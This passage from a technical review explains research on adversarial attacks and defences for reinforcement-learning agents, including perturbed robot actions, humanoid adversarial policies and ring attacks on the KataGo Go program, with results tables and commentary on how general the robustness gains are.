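$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|a_t-a_{t-1}\|_2^2.$$

A joint that holds a steady command of 0.5 scores 0, while one that alternates between 1 and -1 scores 4. The comparison would need several agents of each kind.

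### Attacks on the agent's actions

*Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) measures a change in behaviour. A simulated robot has to drive to a goal, while an attacker, also a reinforcement learning agent, adds numbers to the robot's commands to steer it to a different goal. Whenever the robot reaches either goal, a new pair appears. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

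Lee and colleagues tried three kinds of adversarial training. Training both sides from scratch failed, and so did training a new agent against an attacker that was already skilled. What worked was to take a trained agent and fine-tune it against a trained attacker. The table gives the average number of goals reached per episode when the two goals were at least 0.5 apart:

| Agent | Attacker's goals, under attack | Agent's own goals, under attack | Agent's own goals, no attack |
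|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 10.8 | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| After adversarial training | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.4 |

The attacker reached its goals 44% less often, and the agent reached 18% fewer of its own goals when nobody was attacking. The results were similar for goals further apart.

These averages combine three agents that became robust with two that remained vulnerable. If the attacker still steered the vulnerable two to 10.8 of its goals per episode, the other three must have averaged about 2.9. Lee and colleagues then trained new attackers against all five agents. The three robust agents resisted these as well, so they had learned more than a response to one attacker. The other two were still easy to attack.

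Driving commands range from -1 to 1, and after adversarial training the three robust agents also chose the extreme values significantly more often. Lee and colleagues had already found that, among 20 vanilla agents in the car version of the task, those that used more extreme commands were harder to attack.

Arithmetic may explain this. Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.5 from the forward command. A gentle command of 0.2 becomes -0.3 and the robot reverses, but a command of 1 becomes 0.5 and the robot still moves forward. If the simulator cuts off commands above 1, adding to a command of 1 has no effect.

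This defence works against many attackers, but only if they use this type of attack. The robot drives harder, so the defence isn't caution in the ordinary sense. Lee and colleagues warn that switching between extremes would wear out a real machine.

It could also make the robot more sensitive to errors in its observations. If an agent switches from full left to full right at some point, a tiny error near that point can reverse its steering. SA-PPO's penalty discourages such jumps. Adversarial training may therefore encourage or discourage them, depending on what the attacker can alter. Testing Lee and colleagues' three robust agents with slightly wrong sensor readings would be a good way to check this.

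### Planning for altered actions

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train against altered actions without a second player. Like WocaR-RL, their method has an extra Q-network for the worst case. Its target is

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\Big],$$

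where $a'$ is the action the policy chooses in the next state $s'$ and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to it. Suppose a robot near a ledge can walk at a speed of 0.5, worth 8, but any speed above 0.6 sends it over the edge and is worth 0. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the target uses 0, so the state near the ledge looks bad even though the intended action is safe. The policy then trains on a weighted mix of the ordinary Q-value and this worst-case one.

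Nie and colleagues added the method to PPO and to TD3, a successor of DDPG. Each cell gives TD3's clean score and then its score under the strongest of four attacks:

| Training | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla TD3 | 5,548 / 719 | 3,953 / 740 | 3,155 / 621 | 9,745 / 2,941 |
| Random changes to actions | 5,330 / 2,130 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,887 / 778 | 11,167 / 2,902 |
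| Older joint training with an attacker | 705 / 56 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 2,865 / 806 | 1,461 / 676 |
| Worst-case Q-network | 6,228 / 2,853 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 3,618 / 914 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The older method, which trains the agent alongside an attacker, loses about 85% of the clean score on HalfCheetah and even more on Ant. The worst-case Q-network scores best throughout, with and without an attack.

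On HalfCheetah, though, its agent keeps only 27% of its clean score under attack, compared with 30% for the vanilla agent. It still scores higher under attack because it is a better agent overall. The gain in robustness is much clearer on Ant, where the share kept rises from 13% to 46%. Random changes to the actions give about two thirds of Ant's improvement under attack, so much of that benefit doesn't require worst-case changes.

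The strongest attack uses the same type of Q-network as the defence, trained separately for each agent. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning might find weaknesses that this attack misses.

### Retraining against an opponent that falls over

An opponent can attack an agent just by moving its own body. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied games between simulated humanoids. In one, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against old versions of its opponent for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps.

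The new blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one.

The runner lost to the fallen blocker because of how it reacted to seeing the blocker's position. When Gleave and colleagues hid that position, the runner won 99% of games against the fallen blocker, though it did worse against a normal one. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the runner's falls, because blockers that moved at random or stayed limp were also unfamiliar and won less than 1% of games.

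Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner in two ways. Training only against the fallen blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal one. Training against a random choice of the two blockers gave about the same protection and kept most of the runner's skill against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 48% to 57%. Similarly, the leaning robot needed to keep facing both kinds of push.

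New blockers trained against both retrained runners won at least as often as the first blocker had against the original runner, but they won differently, by lying in the way and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining protects against attacks that merely confuse the runner. Hiding the new blockers from the retrained runners would test this, since a runner that still fell would be tripping rather than confused.

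The new blockers also beat the original runner, so retraining didn't create the weakness to tripping. It only removed an easier way for blockers to win. When an adversarially trained agent seems to have a new weakness, it is worth running the same attack on the vanilla agent to check whether the weakness was already there.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) presents a more encouraging result. It reports that retraining a victim against the stronger adversaries its method produced also made the victim substantially more resilient to adversaries from other algorithms. This is a broader test than replaying one opponent, but it would be as demanding as Gleave and colleagues' test only if those other adversaries had been trained against the retrained victim.

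### Go programs and ring-shaped groups

General skill is easier to judge in Go, because people can say what idea the program is missing. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, has trouble with groups of stones that form a ring. An adversary that loses to amateurs can lead KataGo into building such a ring and then capture it, because KataGo fails to protect it in time. Beginners can learn to defend against this trick.

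*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of adversarial training. In the first, KataGo's developer had started a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contain the trick. In the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which the program trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, and the adversary then trained against the improved program.

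Both programs learned to beat attackers they had prepared for. The original adversary never won against KataGo after the practice positions, and the nine-round program lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. New adversaries did much better. Search is the number of positions the program examines per move, and more search makes it stronger:

| Program | Adversary | Search | Adversary's win rate |
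|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no adversarial training | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary, trained on this program | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
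| After nine rounds | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |

In the gift attack, the program needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. The attack took only 6% as much computing as training the program.

Adversarial training made the programs harder to beat. The separately trained attack nearly stopped working when they searched 4,096 positions per move, whereas the original attack had won almost every game against the unprotected program at that setting. The protection is incomplete, however, since the ninth adversary won 42% of games against a program searching 16 times as many positions.

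The failures show that the programs had not grasped the general idea of the ring attack. The new rings differ from the old ones in size, location and the stones inside them. To a person these differences are minor, and the defence is about equally easy each time. Even the separately trained adversary, which started from a version that didn't use rings, found another ring attack.

The weakness to ring attacks doesn't depend on the type of network. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional filters, without adversarial training. An adapted ring attack beat it in 78% of games when it searched 65,536 positions per move. They suspect the cause is learning mainly through self-play, because a program rarely meets a ring attack from an opponent with the same weakness.

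Training against more varied attacks might still produce the general skill. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so the program trained against only nine adversaries. If generating attacks took less computing, researchers could train on many kinds of ring and hold some kinds back for testing. If losses to those unseen kinds fell steadily as the number of kinds in training grew, the program would be learning the general skill and not just a list of examples.
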